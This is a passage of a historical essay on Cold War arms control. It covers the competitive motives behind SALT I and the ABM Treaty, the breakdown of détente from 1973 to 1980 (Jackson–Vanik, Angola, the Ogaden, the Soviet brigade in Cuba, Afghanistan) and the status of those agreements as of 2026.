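Maurer and the political scientist Brendan Green argue that American leaders also used arms control to gain an advantage. Maurer distinguishes this from using it to stabilise the balance or move towards disarmament, and he thinks the ABM Treaty succeeded because it served more than one purpose. The State Department and the US arms control agency wanted the treaty because they thought missile defences were destabilising. Laird and Packard wanted to hold back Soviet defences until Congress would pay for American ones, which they expected to be better.

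The negotiating record supports Maurer's account of Laird and Packard. When Congress seemed willing to fund more sites, the Pentagon pressed for four American ABM sites to one Soviet site. The American negotiators later asked for two to one, and the Soviets refused that as well. Laird and Packard then proposed that the United States put thousands of small interceptors beside its silos while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought the Soviets would accept only equality. The Pentagon did get a treaty that allowed research on new kinds of defence, some testing, and withdrawal if a country's supreme interests were in danger.

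Green argues more broadly in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders never trusted the nuclear stalemate to last. Many theorists hold that more weapons are pointless once each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. According to Green, American leaders feared that Congress would not pay for a race in numbers, but believed that American industry would win a race in technology. In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that Washington therefore used arms control to cap the size of arsenals and left MIRVs and cruise missiles unrestricted.

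Some leaders did think this way. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Schlesinger, as defence secretary, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they would be hard to verify. The 1972 terms are also consistent with this thinking, since the United States accepted a freeze on launchers, which it was not building, and kept the MIRVs it was deploying.

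But Nixon and Kissinger may not have cared much about the terms. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, they wanted a deal for the sake of détente, whatever its details. Green's critics raise further doubts in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021). Charles Glaser thinks Green underestimates both how safe American forces were from attack and how much the military influenced policy. Green replies that he found little sign of that influence in thousands of documents. Fiona Cunningham points out that the records do not show how American leaders expected better weapons to help them in a crisis if the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities. Her objection weakens Green's case that their choice to compete was rational, though it does not refute his evidence that they made that choice.

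Both governments had chosen to build MIRVs before they signed SALT I. The United States had deployed its first MIRVs two years earlier, and the Soviet Union had begun developing its three main MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations*, a paper by the historian Stephan Kieninger, says that the agreement spurred the arms race and led to a large build-up, but these dates suggest that it played a smaller role in moving the race into warheads. SALT I did not restrict the MIRV programmes, and its freeze on launchers may have made them more attractive.

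If Washington meant to keep its lead in MIRVs, the policy worked only for a while. The United States had about 2.2 strategic warheads for every Soviet one in 1970 and 1.5 in 1980. The Soviet Union overtook it in land-based warheads because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more of them. In 1980, American missiles in silos carried about 2,150 warheads, and Soviet ones carried roughly 5,450. American officials who had welcomed the 1972 freeze as a good deal began to worry by the mid-1970s that Moscow had gained more from it.

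Maurer has since recommended a competitive approach for future talks. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* summarises the first rule, which is that Washington should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. MIRVs were such a technology in 1972, and leaving them out of the limits produced the threat to American silos that critics later held against SALT II. A ban might have prevented that threat, but Moscow would have had to give up MIRVs before testing any and accept a way to verify that the United States had removed its own.

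## How détente broke down, 1973 to 1980

At the end of 1972 the prospects for cooperation between Washington and Moscow looked better than at any time since 1945, according to Vladislav Zubok's *Détente's Decline and Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979*, which draws on Soviet archives, diaries and memoirs. Seven years later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside.

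Relations worsened in four areas. Congress and Moscow quarrelled over trade from 1972 until January 1975. Both superpowers intervened in Angola in 1975, and the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in a war between Ethiopia and Somalia in 1977–78. Politicians of both parties in Washington were attacking détente by 1975, and disagreements with Moscow grew during Carter's first months in office in 1977. New Soviet missiles alarmed Western Europe from 1976, and in December 1979 NATO decided to deploy its own.

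### Trade and emigration

In October 1972 the two governments signed a package of trade agreements. Soviet exports would no longer face discriminatory tariffs in the United States, and American exporters would get government credit for sales to the Soviet Union. Congress had to approve these benefits, and it had reason to hesitate because in August the Soviet government had begun charging Jewish emigrants for their education. Fewer than 400 people paid this "exit tax" in its first two months, for a total of 1.5 million rubles, or an average of more than 3,750 each.

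Jewish emigration was rising, from about 2,700 people in 1969 to almost 30,000 in 1972, but the tax still caused an outcry in the United States. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, proposed withholding the trade benefits until the Soviet Union let people leave freely, and Charles Vanik sponsored the measure in the House. The Jackson–Vanik amendment was a form of linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on a rival's conduct on another. Nixon and Kissinger also used linkage, but they wanted to use trade to reward Soviet restraint abroad, and Jackson took control of it away from them.

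Brezhnev tried to save the agreements by quietly telling the KGB (the Soviet security service) and the interior ministry to waive the tax for most emigrants, but officials ignored him. On 20 March 1973 he complained to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that "Jackson pre-empted us". The government then stopped collecting the tax in most cases, but did not announce the change because that might look like a concession. Jackson responded by demanding freedom of emigration in general. Soviet leaders could not see why another superpower should set political terms for a deal that benefited both sides. They also worried about their Arab allies, and about other Soviet nationalities who might want to leave.

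Congress passed the amendment in December 1974, and Moscow cancelled the trade agreements the next month. The Soviet Union could no longer get American credit for oil and gas pipelines and turned to Western Europe. The political damage was probably greater than the economic loss, since Zubok thinks the chances of a large expansion in trade had been remote. Soviet industrial managers no longer stood to gain from détente, and Jackson had shown that a senator could defeat the White House on policy towards Moscow. Trade might not have persuaded Moscow to show restraint elsewhere, however. The Soviet scholar Georgi Mirski, in *Soviet-American Relations in the Third World*, finds it hard to imagine any American reward large enough to keep Moscow out of local conflicts.

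### Angola

A revolution in Portugal in April 1974 opened the way to independence for its African colonies. In Angola, rival movements fought for power. The Soviet Union began sending arms to the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA) in December 1974, days after the Vladivostok summit. In July 1975 Ford secretly ordered the CIA to help the MPLA's opponents, and South African forces later invaded on their side. By November Cuban combat troops were fighting for the MPLA, which went on to win.

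American leaders assumed Moscow had sent the Cubans. Former officials from both countries discussed the question at conferences in the 1990s, and the Soviet participants, whom Mirski quotes, contradicted one another. Karen Brutents, a former deputy head of the party's International Department, said the leadership as a whole did not know beforehand. Sergei Tarasenko of the foreign ministry said Moscow had telegraphed Havana to stop the operation, but "the planes were already in the air". General Sergei Kondrashov of the KGB said the agency had known of Cuban intentions and told Moscow, so in practice the whole leadership knew.

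Mirski concludes that the Kremlin knew about the Cuban deployment to Angola and pretended to be surprised. But in Zubok's account, Castro sent Brezhnev a plan for moving regular Cuban troops there two weeks after the Helsinki summit of August 1975, and Brezhnev refused to transport them. Soviet leaders therefore knew what Castro wanted to do, but they may not have known that he had gone ahead without them. This would reconcile much of the officials' testimony, though they were speaking from memory almost twenty years later and no Cuban records have settled the matter.

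Once the Cubans were fighting, Moscow backed them with large shipments of arms. It had already abandoned Castro once, in 1962, and had recently lost its influence in Egypt and its hopes of a communist Portugal. Brezhnev also needed a success to report to the party congress of early 1976. When his adviser Georgy Arbatov warned that Angola would harm détente, another aide, Andrei Alexandrov-Agentov, replied that the Soviet Union had also helped the Spanish Republic in the 1930s. Brezhnev did not take sides at first but later went along with the intervention. He said that the Soviet Union wanted no bases in Angola and that the Americans failed to recognise its "honest intentions".

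Each government thought it was acting within the rules and the other was not. Soviet leaders read the Basic Principles as still allowing them to help revolutionary movements. They could also point out that Kissinger had used the 1973 war to push Soviet influence out of Egypt. He later wrote that Moscow "suffered a major setback in the Middle East and accepted it". By that standard, Washington should have accepted a setback in Angola. Ford and Kissinger saw an important difference in Angola, where thousands of foreign troops had crossed an ocean to decide a civil war. Kissinger warned that the partnership could not "survive any more Angolas".

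### The Ogaden war

In July 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia inhabited mainly by Somalis. Both governments called themselves socialist and were on good terms with Moscow, which had a naval base in Somalia. Mirski says the Soviet leaders chose Ethiopia for practical reasons, because it was larger and more important. In January 1978 Cuban troops and the Ethiopian army began a counter-offensive that drove the Somali forces out.

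The American complaint was weaker than it had been over Angola, since Somalia had started the war and Moscow was helping the country under attack. But Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought that if Moscow could send Cubans to two African wars without consequences, it might do the same in Rhodesia, where guerrillas were fighting a white minority government. He later said that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". At the time, Carter and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, rejected Brzezinski's tougher line and kept negotiating, so the war did not prevent the signing of SALT II, but it added to Carter's distrust of Moscow. In May 1978 Carter wrote to Brzezinski that growing Soviet power might tempt Moscow to exploit local conflicts, and sent him to Beijing to improve relations with China, though Vance had warned that this would harm relations with Moscow.

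Soviet leaders had no master plan for Africa. Andropov, the head of the KGB, said that they "were dragged into Africa". Oleg Troianovski, a former ambassador to the United Nations, recalled at one of the conferences that China constantly accused Moscow of appeasing the Americans, and that this sometimes led Moscow to make decisions it would not otherwise have made. Higher oil prices after 1973 also made intervention affordable, with Soviet foreign-currency earnings from oil and gas reaching $20 billion a year during the decade. American officials could see the arms and troops without knowing how haphazardly Moscow had decided to send them.

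### The loss of support in Washington

Nixon had restrained conservative critics of détente until the Watergate scandal weakened him and forced him to resign in August 1974. When Ford returned from Vladivostok that November, critics complained that he had let the Soviet Union keep its largest missiles. In 1975 he declined to receive the exiled Soviet writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn at the White House, which caused another uproar. Early in 1976, while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination, Ford stopped using the word "détente". Soviet leaders did not understand how weak he was. They had regarded Nixon as a kind of "American General Secretary" and expected his successor to control Congress.

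Critics also challenged the government's estimates of Soviet power. In 1976 the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, review the same intelligence as his own analysts. The panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Moscow was seeking military superiority and thought it could win a nuclear war. Its findings reached the press before Carter took office. Nitze was a member of the panel. In November 1976 he and other former officials founded the Committee on the Present Danger, which became a leading opponent of SALT II.

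Team B was right that Soviet missiles were improving quickly, but it overestimated several programmes. Zubok finds that the Soviet Union never gained the ability to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. Still, the alarm had some basis. In January 1977 Brezhnev declared in Tula that the Soviet Union did not seek superiority, hoping to help Carter resist talk of a Soviet threat. But Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official, wrote in his diary that "the noise about the Soviet threat is based on facts" and that only a change in military policy would end it.

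Carter wanted deeper arms cuts and more attention to human rights. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 had included promises on the movement of people and information, which Gromyko accepted because, as he told the Politburo, "we remain the masters in our own house". Soviet citizens then formed groups to report violations to foreign journalists. In early 1977 the KGB arrested several of their leaders. Moscow protested that Carter's policy broke the Basic Principles of 1972, and ten days later he invited the exiled dissident Vladimir Bukovsky to the White House. Soviet leaders could not believe that a president cared about individual prisoners, so they assumed the campaign was propaganda.

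In March 1977 Vance brought two arms proposals to Moscow. The main one would have eliminated half of the largest Soviet missiles, while the United States promised only not to deploy similar ones. According to Zubok, this proposal came from Jackson's analysts. The other followed the Vladivostok terms but postponed the questions of American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber, which Moscow had thought were nearly settled.

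Brezhnev felt that he had sacrificed his health for the Vladivostok agreement. He had suffered a seizure there, carried on against his doctors' advice, and shouted at his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, over the telephone until Grechko accepted the terms. Carter now wanted to renegotiate those terms. Brezhnev and Gromyko did not let Vance read out the second proposal, and Vance later said, "We got a wet rug in the face."

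The failure of Carter's plan delayed the next summit until June 1979. The plan would have made both sides safer than the treaty he eventually signed, because it addressed the threat to missile silos. But it required Moscow to give up existing weapons in exchange for a promise, and it came from a president who had been in office for two months. An earlier treaty would have reached the Senate before the Ogaden counter-offensive and well before the next presidential election, though nobody can know whether senators would have approved it.

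### Missiles for Europe

During the decade after 1972 the Soviet Union produced 4,125 long-range missiles for silos and submarines, and the United States produced 929. Many of the Soviet missiles must have replaced older ones or gone to tests and reserves, since SALT limited the number of launchers. Brezhnev did not resist his military on this. In December 1975 he complained to his speechwriters that whenever the Americans announced new weapons, the defence ministry told him it could not guarantee security without more money, and he said that he gave it to them "again and again".

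SALT did not cover missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, to replace older and less accurate weapons. Soviet generals saw it as an overdue answer to the American bases around the Soviet Union and to British and French nuclear forces, which Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok to leave out of the count. West Europeans saw it as a new threat aimed only at them. Brezhnev had refused to discuss the missile when he visited West Germany in 1973, before any had been deployed.

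On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe, beginning in 1983, and offered Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. Some of these missiles could hit Soviet territory within minutes. Washington and Moscow could each describe their own missiles as a response, because no agreement defined what the balance in Europe should be.

### A Soviet brigade in Cuba

Soviet troops had been in Cuba since 1962, but one of their units caused a crisis in the summer of 1979, while the Senate was considering SALT II. Stansfield Turner, who was director of the CIA at the time, writes in *The stupidity of "intelligence"* that Brzezinski had ordered a review of Soviet military activity on the island that spring. Turner told the intelligence agencies to search their files. In early July the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found an old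 conclusion that the Soviets had a unit in Cuba that they called a brigade.

*Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree* (Oberdorfer, 1979), published in the Washington Post, describes what happened next. On 17 July Senator Richard Stone of Florida, acting on a tip from an aide, asked about a Soviet brigade in Cuba during a hearing on SALT II. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, and the intelligence chiefs helped draft a reassuring statement for the Foreign Relations Committee. It said that there was no evidence of a substantial increase in Soviet forces and that intelligence showed no significant Soviet unit other than the known advisers. Two days later the CIA secretly concluded that a brigade headquarters did exist. Vance nevertheless repeated the cautious wording in a letter to Stone on 27 July, which some intelligence officials considered a lie.

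In August satellites photographed the unit on manoeuvres with tanks and artillery. Analysts now called it a "Soviet combat brigade" to distinguish it from a training unit, apparently without considering how alarming the phrase would sound. Most senior officials were on holiday, and those who remained hoped to keep the matter quiet until September.

A trade magazine, Aviation Week, then telephoned to say it was about to print the story. It was bluffing, but officials believed it and hurriedly informed eight leading members of Congress. One was Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who supported SALT II and faced a hard re-election campaign in Idaho. On 30 August he called reporters to his home. *Standoff in Cuba*, a magazine article, reported that he demanded "the immediate withdrawal of all Russian combat troops from Cuba". A week later he said the Senate would not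 approve the treaty while the troops remained.

Vance and Carter then declared the status quo unacceptable. A friendly senator warned Vance that this implied he could change it, so the public would see anything less as a failure. This was a poor bargaining position. When the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, asked whether the unit threatened the United States or violated the understandings of 1962, American officials answered no to both.

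Moscow said the unit was a training centre that had been in Cuba for 17 years. According to the State Department's record of a meeting on 17 September, Vance suggested ways for the Soviets to ease American concerns without appearing to back down, such as closing the brigade's headquarters or removing its tanks. Gromyko rejected these ideas in New York later that month. He compared the evidence, according to the American account, to a change in the width of Soviet soldiers' trousers. He also pointed out that the United States had about 5,000 troops in Turkey and 44,500 in Japan, both close to Soviet territory. Vance warned that failure to settle the dispute would kill SALT II.

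Vance also admitted that American analysts could not trace the unit continuously back to 1962. They had seen construction at its camp in 1975 and 1976 but had not seen it train with Cubans since. If an old unit had changed its role, both governments may have been partly right. The Wilson Center describes the unit as a remnant of the forces sent during and after the missile crisis, and no evidence has shown that Moscow had recently sent a new one.

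On 26 September Carter appealed to Brezhnev over the hotline, writing that it would be a tragedy if the dispute endangered SALT II, but the message did not make Brezhnev trust American intelligence about Soviet troops. The CPSU Politburo's *Minutes of CPSU CC Politburo Meeting* (1979) record Brezhnev telling his colleagues that the Americans had "dreamed up" the story. Nobody asked why Carter might believe it. Brezhnev's reply, printed in the CPSU Politburo's *CPSU CC Politburo Decision with Brezhnev-Carter Hotline Correspondence* (1979), told Carter, "My advice to you: drop this version." It also promised that the training centre would remain one. The Politburo sent the text to Castro for his agreement before replying to Carter.

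Carter ended the confrontation with a televised speech on 1 October. In the speech, *Peace and National Security* (Carter, 1979), he described a unit of two or three thousand men with about 40 tanks and no means of attacking the United States. The brigade stayed in Cuba, but Carter announced more surveillance and a military headquarters in Florida. He accepted the Soviet assurances and asked the Senate to approve SALT II.

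Turner later called the affair the most serious intelligence failure of his time at the CIA and blamed poor information sharing between agencies. But the CIA had helped produce the phrase "combat brigade", and the decisive mistakes were political. Church and the administration made demands before finding out whether the Soviet Union had done anything new.

### SALT II in the Senate

SALT II was in trouble before the dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba. The treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate, and in July the administration expected a hard fight, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. push in Senate*. Two months before the treaty was complete, retired officers had called it an "act of phased surrender", according to The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America*. The American Security Council's film clip *The United States and SALT* (1979) argued that nobody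 could verify the range of a cruise missile or be sure how many warheads a Soviet missile carried. It also predicted that the treaty would lull Congress into neglecting defence.

The brigade gave these opponents an example that voters could understand. Jackson said the treaty was dead unless the troops left. Time's *The Storm over Cuba* asked how Washington could monitor weapons deep inside the Soviet Union if a brigade 90 miles from Florida had surprised it. The comparison was misleading, because satellites can count missile silos more easily than they can establish an infantry unit's purpose. That season, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the treaty would make Soviet strategic forces easier to monitor, according to a White House statement published by the American Presidency Project.

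The treaty's prospects recovered somewhat in October. Guidry (1979), in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*, reported that it had passed what might be its last major obstacle in the Foreign Relations Committee. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, was inclined to vote for it and expected a vote that year. In November the committee recommended approval, nine to six. Some members wanted more disarmament, and FAS's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) reports that Senator George McGovern won the committee's unanimous consent to a declaration calling for deeper cuts in the next treaty.

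*Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*, a newspaper report, quoted Byrd as saying that a tax bill and the Armed Services Committee's wish to study military spending made a debate on the treaty before Christmas only marginally likely. On 17 December Carter answered a group of 19 senators who had concerns about the treaty and the military balance. Without most of their votes he would have struggled to reach the 67 needed to approve the treaty. Three days later the committee adopted a report against it by ten votes to none, with seven abstaining.

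The brigade dispute consumed most of September and made it harder for moderate senators to support SALT II, so the Senate had not begun its main debate when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Turner wrote that the brigade report played "a direct part in scuttling" the treaty, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It is impossible to say whether the treaty would have passed without the dispute. Just before the invasion, it lacked a secure two-thirds majority, but the Senate had not rejected it and Carter was still trying to win votes.

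### Afghanistan

In April 1978, Afghan communists seized power in a coup. At a 1995 conference, Brutents said the Soviet Union had nothing to do with it, while Dobrynin thought Moscow had supported it for ideological reasons. Zubok finds that even the KGB learned of the coup only afterwards. The new rulers, Nur Mohammad Taraki and his deputy Hafizullah Amin, purged their rivals and imposed reforms that provoked a revolt. In March 1979, rebels in the city of Herat killed Soviet advisers and their families, and Taraki asked Moscow for troops.

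In the spring of 1979, the Politburo first leaned towards sending troops to Afghanistan, then changed its mind overnight. Gromyko warned that an invasion would destroy everything they had achieved in détente and arms reductions and prevent the summit with Carter. Andropov said that they could save the revolution only "with the aid of our bayonets", which he considered unacceptable. Détente was still strong enough to give Soviet leaders a reason for restraint.

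By December that reason had almost disappeared. Amin had overthrown Taraki and had him killed, weeks after Brezhnev promised to support Taraki. The KGB reported that Amin was meeting secretly with Americans, and Soviet leaders feared, on very thin evidence, that he would change sides as Sadat had done in Egypt. On 8 December Andropov and the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, warned Brezhnev that American missiles might appear in Afghanistan. Two days later Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, argued that an invasion would turn the Islamic world against the Soviet Union, and Andropov told him to leave policy to the party.

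Zubok calls NATO's missile decision the last straw, because the Politburo approved the invasion of Afghanistan on the same day, 12 December. But General Valentin Varennikov, whom Mirski cites, remembered that the Soviet leaders had decided on 10 December, and Andropov and Ustinov had been preparing the operation since the autumn. Soviet analysts had predicted NATO's decision a few days ahead, so the prospect of it could have helped persuade Brezhnev, but the plan did not originate with it.

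Brutents recalled that some people in Moscow at the end of 1979 were asking, in effect, "What have we got to lose?" SALT II was stuck in the Senate, the quarrel over the brigade had convinced many Soviet officials that someone in Washington wanted a confrontation, and trade had never recovered. Brutents had been sceptical of the invasion of Afghanistan, and officials who look back on a disaster tend to remember foreign causes for it. But his recollection fits the Politburo's discussion in March, when Gromyko had listed what there was to lose. The decline of détente thus helped cause the invasion, which then ended détente altogether.

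Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979, killed Amin and installed a new government. Carter and Brzezinski believed that Moscow might be starting a drive towards the Persian Gulf's oil. Soviet archives later showed no such plan, but Washington could not have known that. Carter stopped grain sales, called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics and suspended most talks and exchanges. On 3 January 1980 he asked Byrd to delay the Senate debate on SALT II. He probably had little choice, since hardly any senator could have voted for an agreement with Moscow that month. He did not withdraw the treaty or say that it had become a bad one.

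### Why détente failed

Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who took part in the SALT talks and later wrote their history, stressed that the two sides had incompatible ideas of détente and that each sought advantages it would have denied the other. Kissinger's conduct in Egypt and Brezhnev's in Angola support him. But the two governments already held these ideas in 1972, and they still agreed on the outline of SALT II a year after a dangerous war in the Middle East. Their disagreement made détente fragile but did not determine when it would break down.

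Rivalry in the Third World explains more of the timing. The historian Odd Arne Westad puts superpower interventions there at the centre of the Cold War, and Mirski thinks détente collapsed mainly because of them. Soviet and Cuban intervention in Angola discredited détente among Americans who had never followed the missile talks, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended it. Yet Senator Henry Jackson had won his fight over trade with the Soviet Union almost a year before Cuban combat troops reached Angola, and Carter still signed SALT II after the Ogaden war.

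In *The Soviet Union and detente of the 1970s*, Zubok (2008) puts more weight on Soviet overreach and on Brezhnev himself. He argues that Moscow overextended itself in the Third World and failed to gain what it expected from détente. As Brezhnev's health failed, Gromyko, Andropov and the defence minister ran foreign policy, and none of them wanted to challenge the others. Zubok thinks détente would have survived if Brezhnev had kept working for it. This is hard to accept in full, because Brezhnev had rarely worked harder than at Vladivostok, and Ford still could not defend the result at home.

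American domestic politics damaged détente first. Congress had tied trade to emigration by the end of 1974, and after Watergate no president could promise Moscow that the Senate would approve a treaty he had signed. Soviet leaders helped détente's critics by building missiles, arresting dissidents and helping to send troops abroad. Jackson and Nitze would have had a much weaker case against SALT II without Angola and the new missiles. Moscow, in turn, would have had more to lose by invading Afghanistan if détente had not already suffered defeats in Congress.

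Fading fear of nuclear war is the weakest of these explanations. Brezhnev told Ford at Vladivostok that the world wanted to know above all how to prevent a nuclear war, and that both countries were wasting billions on weapons. He still seemed to take the danger seriously, yet he kept funding the missiles. Americans were thinking less about nuclear war by then, which may have made it less risky for politicians to attack arms control. But by 1979 many opponents of SALT II themselves feared a Soviet first strike, which they thought the treaty would make easier.

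## Which measures lasted after 1980, and why

Washington and Moscow agreed on eleven main measures between the Cuban crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and nine were still legally in force in December 2026. The two that had ended, the ABM Treaty and the SALT limits on missile launchers, were the only ones that capped the two sides' strategic forces.

However, a measure can stay in force even if it is violated or has little effect. Moscow ran a large biological weapons programme while belonging to the treaty that banned it, and the 1973 pledge to prevent nuclear war has had little visible effect since the year it was signed. The table therefore lists legal status and use separately. Its last three rows are later measures that grew out of the earlier ones.

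| Measure | Fate by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | In force but apparently idle | Moscow said in 2024 that the presidents were not using it |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | In force and observed | No country has tested in the atmosphere since 1980 |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | In force, no proven breach | Washington accuses Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for orbit |
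| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | In force and used | International inspections continue; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | In force, partly used | Launch notices continue; reports of accidents are rare |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | In force and used, with breaches | Close passes by Russian aircraft and ships since 2014 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | In force, broken in secret | Russia admitted the Soviet programme in 1992 |
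| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Abandoned | The United States left in June 2002 |
| SALT limits, 1972 and 1979 | Observed without being law, then abandoned | The United States exceeded them in November 1986 |
| Basic Principles, 1972, and Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Idle; only the 1973 text is a binding agreement | Neither government relies on them in disputes |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | In force since 1990 but idle | Neither side openly tests |
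| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | In force and used | Russia gave notice of a missile launch in November 2024 |
| Halt to nuclear tests, 1990–92 | Observed without being law, but disputed | Washington says Moscow has broken it |
| New START, 2010 | Expired | Ended on 5 February 2026 |

### Messages, notices and ships

The two governments have replaced the hotline's equipment twice. In July 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and diagrams as well as text, and in 1988 they shut down the teleprinters. Since 2008 the link has been a secure computer network on which operators coordinate by chat and send the leaders' messages by e-mail. Leaders used the hotline over Poland in 1981, Lebanon in 1982 and the Gulf War in 1991. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that a secure line between the presidents existed but that they were not using it.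 Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin have since spoken by telephone and met in person, so they may have had other ways to talk.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle more routine traffic. John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement in 1972, was one of the two senators who proposed them. The centres opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. At first their staff exchanged the notices required by the Accidents Measures Agreement and the naval agreement, but the centres now cover more than 16 agreements. In 2013 the two governments extended their use to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama's administration warned Moscow against interfering in the American election, apparently through the centres, although popular accounts say he used the hotline.

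Russia stopped sending the notices required by New START in 2023 but said it would continue to announce long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Moscow had warned Washington about 30 minutes earlier, although the 1988 agreement did not cover missiles of that range. Moscow had an obvious reason to give a warning, because American officers watching the launch would have had only minutes to work out where the missile was going.

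There is less evidence that the 1971 agreement's duty to report accidents affected what governments did. In October 1986 a fire broke out near Bermuda on K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Gorbachev informed Reagan within about a day and assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. It is unclear whether he thought the agreement required this. He had been heavily criticised that spring for the slow Soviet announcement of the Chernobyl disaster, which gave him another reason to be prompt.

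Other notices have not lasted as well. States agreed in 1974 to register their satellites with the United Nations. Russia largely complied until a July 2025 law ended disclosure about military satellites, and it left the satellite Kosmos-2600 out of its report in February 2026, according to *Russia will no longer notify the UN about its military satellites*, a summary of a Space.com article by the Ukrainian agency UNN. Registering a military satellite mostly helps other countries, whereas a launch notice protects the country that sends it from a mistaken response.

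The naval agreement survived the freeze in relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two navies still held their yearly review. It applies only on the high seas, so it did not settle disputes over territorial waters. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. The following year the two governments agreed on a common interpretation of the right to pass through territorial waters. The Soviet Union also signed similar agreements with Britain, West Germany, France and other NATO members.

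Russian pilots have sometimes ignored the rules of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement since relations worsened in 2014. In April 2016 two Russian bombers repeatedly flew very low past the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, in what American commanders called a simulated attack. In June 2019 an American cruiser and a Russian destroyer nearly collided in the Philippine Sea, and each side blamed the other. Winkler noted in the title of a 2022 article that there was no word of celebrations for the agreement's fiftieth anniversary. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, and there is no public sign that either has.

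### The test ban and the halt to testing

The Limited Test Ban Treaty has lasted best of the measures that restrict weapons. Kimball and Boese (2003; later reprinted as *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*) point out that it outlived the Soviet Union and established a worldwide norm against testing in the atmosphere. It had 124 parties when they wrote.

The present dispute is about underground tests, which the treaty allows. The Soviet Union conducted its last test on 24 October 1990, when it set off eight charges with a combined force of 70 kilotons on Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. The last American test was in September 1992. The United States and Russia both signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each says it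 has kept to its own voluntary halt on testing.

On 29 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He seemed to be referring to a 2021 State Department finding. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the department had concluded that Russia, and possibly China, had conducted very low-yield tests. The comprehensive test ban allows experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, but it prohibits any explosion that starts one, even if its force equals only a few kilograms of TNT.

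At the Geneva disarmament conference in February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, repeated the charge that Russia and China had violated their own halts on tests that produce a nuclear yield. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes his claim; Schneider supports American testing. Later that month, *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (ARY News, 2026) reported that another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, had said the United States was ready for such tests. Yeaw added that this did not mean returning to huge explosions in the atmosphere, so even the official arguing for new tests planned to stay within the 1963 treaty.

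Russia and China deny the accusations. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the American preparations a direct threat to the moratorium on testing, according to Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), a Russian state media report. She said Russia still observed its own moratorium but would respond if the United States or another signatory tested.

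Outsiders cannot easily settle who is right. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), a paper from a group of American, Russian and German experts, describes tests of this size as nearly undetectable. The United States, Russia and China also conduct permitted experiments at their old test sites, and the Arms Control Association warns that another government could mistake these for nuclear explosions or use them as an excuse to resume testing. The old worry about muffling a test in a cavity has also returned. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to improve the detection of muffled tests like those Washington accuses China of hiding.

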